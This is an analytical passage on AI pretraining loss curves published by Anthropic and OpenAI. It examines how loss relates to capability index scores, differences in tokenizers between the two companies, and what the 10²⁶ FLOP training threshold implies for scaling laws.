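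GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. A limit based only on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

The same numbers help explain the pessimism about pretraining in early 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, a solid gain for a model that people remember as a failure. But OpenAI had already released o1, which scored higher than GPT-4.5 and had a pretraining loss almost identical to GPT-4o's. Anyone who judged pretraining by comparing the newest large model with the best model available would have concluded that it had stopped working.

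Loss can still be a useful measure of pretraining, since the sharpest contrasts in Kaplan's table are all between models that had very different amounts of reinforcement learning. But the table does mean that we can't infer from a flat loss curve that AI progress has stalled, or from a rising score that pretraining is still improving.

### Why the capability scores did not bend in 2026

If a lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden fall in loss should make scores rise faster. METR found no such acceleration at the start of 2026 in either the Epoch index or an index of its own. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes.

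They think test scores depend on both the quality of the base model, which loss measures, and how well the model uses a long output, for instance by working through a problem in many steps before it answers. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as they need, so better use of long outputs can raise scores while the loss stays the same. The balance between the two changed over time at OpenAI. A period with little progress in loss and a lot in the use of long outputs could therefore produce much the same rise in scores as a period with the opposite mix.

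METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Scoring the models with a short, fixed limit on output would be one way to test it. If the explanation is right, those scores should follow the loss more closely, with slow progress until 2026 and faster progress afterwards.

The timing of earlier breaks supports the idea that something besides loss drives the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat then.

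In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the trend by company. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. People have attributed the later speedup to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic couldn't simply have seen the same effect of reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. If each company sped up once for the same reason, the two speedups aren't evidence that progress keeps accelerating.

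Epoch's published scores allow a rough check on 2026. The best score rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 156.2 in early February 2026, or about 13 points a year. It then reached 162.5 by early June, or about 18 points a year, which is somewhat faster but far less than a sevenfold increase. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, and four months is a short period, so even this small increase could be noise.

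There is also no reason to expect the two measures to change equally. Capability indexes and loss use different scales, and nobody knows the formula for converting one to the other. Even if only pretraining affected the scores, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls could correspond to a much smaller change in how fast scores rise.

### Anthropic's steadier curve

The loss of Anthropic's models has fallen more steadily than that of OpenAI's. It was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for the three Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released when it published the curve. Three unreleased models had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

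METR sees signs of a faster fall in 2026, but less clearly than at OpenAI. Part of the difference, it suggests, is that Anthropic's loss had continued to fall before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The rates between some of the published points do rise over time:

| Period | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.017 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | 0.026 |
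| Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model | about 0.04 |

The last rate depends on an unreleased model, and part of the steepening comes from how Anthropic dates its models. It plots a released model at its release date, which can be months after training, but plots an unreleased one at a date when it already exists inside the company. The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. Earlier Claude models presumably existed before their release too, so a fair comparison would date each model by when it finished pretraining.

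The heights of the two companies' loss curves aren't comparable because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Percentage changes are a little more informative. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 16%. Over almost the same period, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's fell by 15%. If we measure to each company's best unreleased model instead, both losses fell by 19%.

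So the two companies made similar relative progress over two and a half years, one mostly at the end and the other more evenly. We would expect this if OpenAI had fallen behind and caught up, but it isn't proof. The two test texts may have different loss floors, and then the same percentage fall in total loss can correspond to very different falls in reducible loss.

### Lower loss on less than 10²⁶ FLOP

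On the day Anthropic published its curve, its co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. California and New York use that threshold to decide which models their AI safety laws cover, and outsiders had generally assumed that the best models were well above it.

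If GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, it used roughly 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 had at most about 4.5 times the compute of GPT-4, which was released in early 2023. At a slope of 1/6, an increase of that size removes only 22% of the reducible loss. The rest of the improvement over that period must have come from something other than the increase in training compute.

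Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed so much that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its training compute is. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single run. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic's scaling-law line moved down, but weak evidence about its slope, because an upper limit on compute for most of the models isn't enough to plot any particular model. The disclosure also contains no information about how much compute OpenAI used.

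It also complicates the idea that progress in pretraining must keep getting more expensive. The original scaling laws predict how loss changes when a developer adds compute to a fixed recipe. Anthropic seems to have lowered its loss mainly by changing the recipe, and those laws don't predict the effect of such changes.

### From dates to compute

The published curves refute the strongest version of the 2024 claim, that pretraining had no gains left. Both companies have since reached much lower losses on text they kept fixed, and OpenAI's loss fell fastest after people had declared pretraining finished. The data-mix and measurement problems could explain these drops only if they were severe and similar at both companies.

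The evidence doesn't rule out weaker claims. In 2024, OpenAI may have been getting poor returns from adding compute to its existing training method, and GPT-4.5's small improvement is consistent with that. Training text may still be running short, with better data and algorithms making up for it so far. Each further reduction in loss may also be worth less than it costs.

The curves can't show a bend in a law about compute, because their horizontal axis is time. The flat years at OpenAI could mean that the company trained on no more compute, or that it trained on much more and gained nothing. Only the second would count against the law. The steep fall of 2026 is just as ambiguous, as the earlier example of the stalled developer shows. The chart against training FLOP that Raschka asked for would resolve a good deal of this:

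| Explanation for the 2026 fall | Position of the new models on a chart of loss against compute |
|---|---|
| More compute, same recipe | Further right, on the old line |
| Better recipe, same slope | Below the old line by the same factor at every budget |
| Better recipe, steeper slope | Further below the old line at larger budgets |
| Shorter tokens | Back on the old line once the loss is per byte |
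| More code in the training mix | Below the old line for code, much less so for other text |

Even that chart wouldn't be a scaling law by itself. The 13 OpenAI models used different recipes, and some may have trained on far more text than was optimal for their size, so a line drawn through them would mix shifts with changes of slope. To separate the two, OpenAI would need to estimate the floor and add smaller models from each recipe, giving each recipe its own line. It probably has such runs already, since it made them for GPT-4.

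Compute figures also wouldn't show whether research had sped up. The line would shift in the same way whether OpenAI applied an old idea for the first time in 2026 or used a new one that an AI system discovered that year. To tell catch-up from faster research, one would need to know when the company found each improvement and how much compute it saved.
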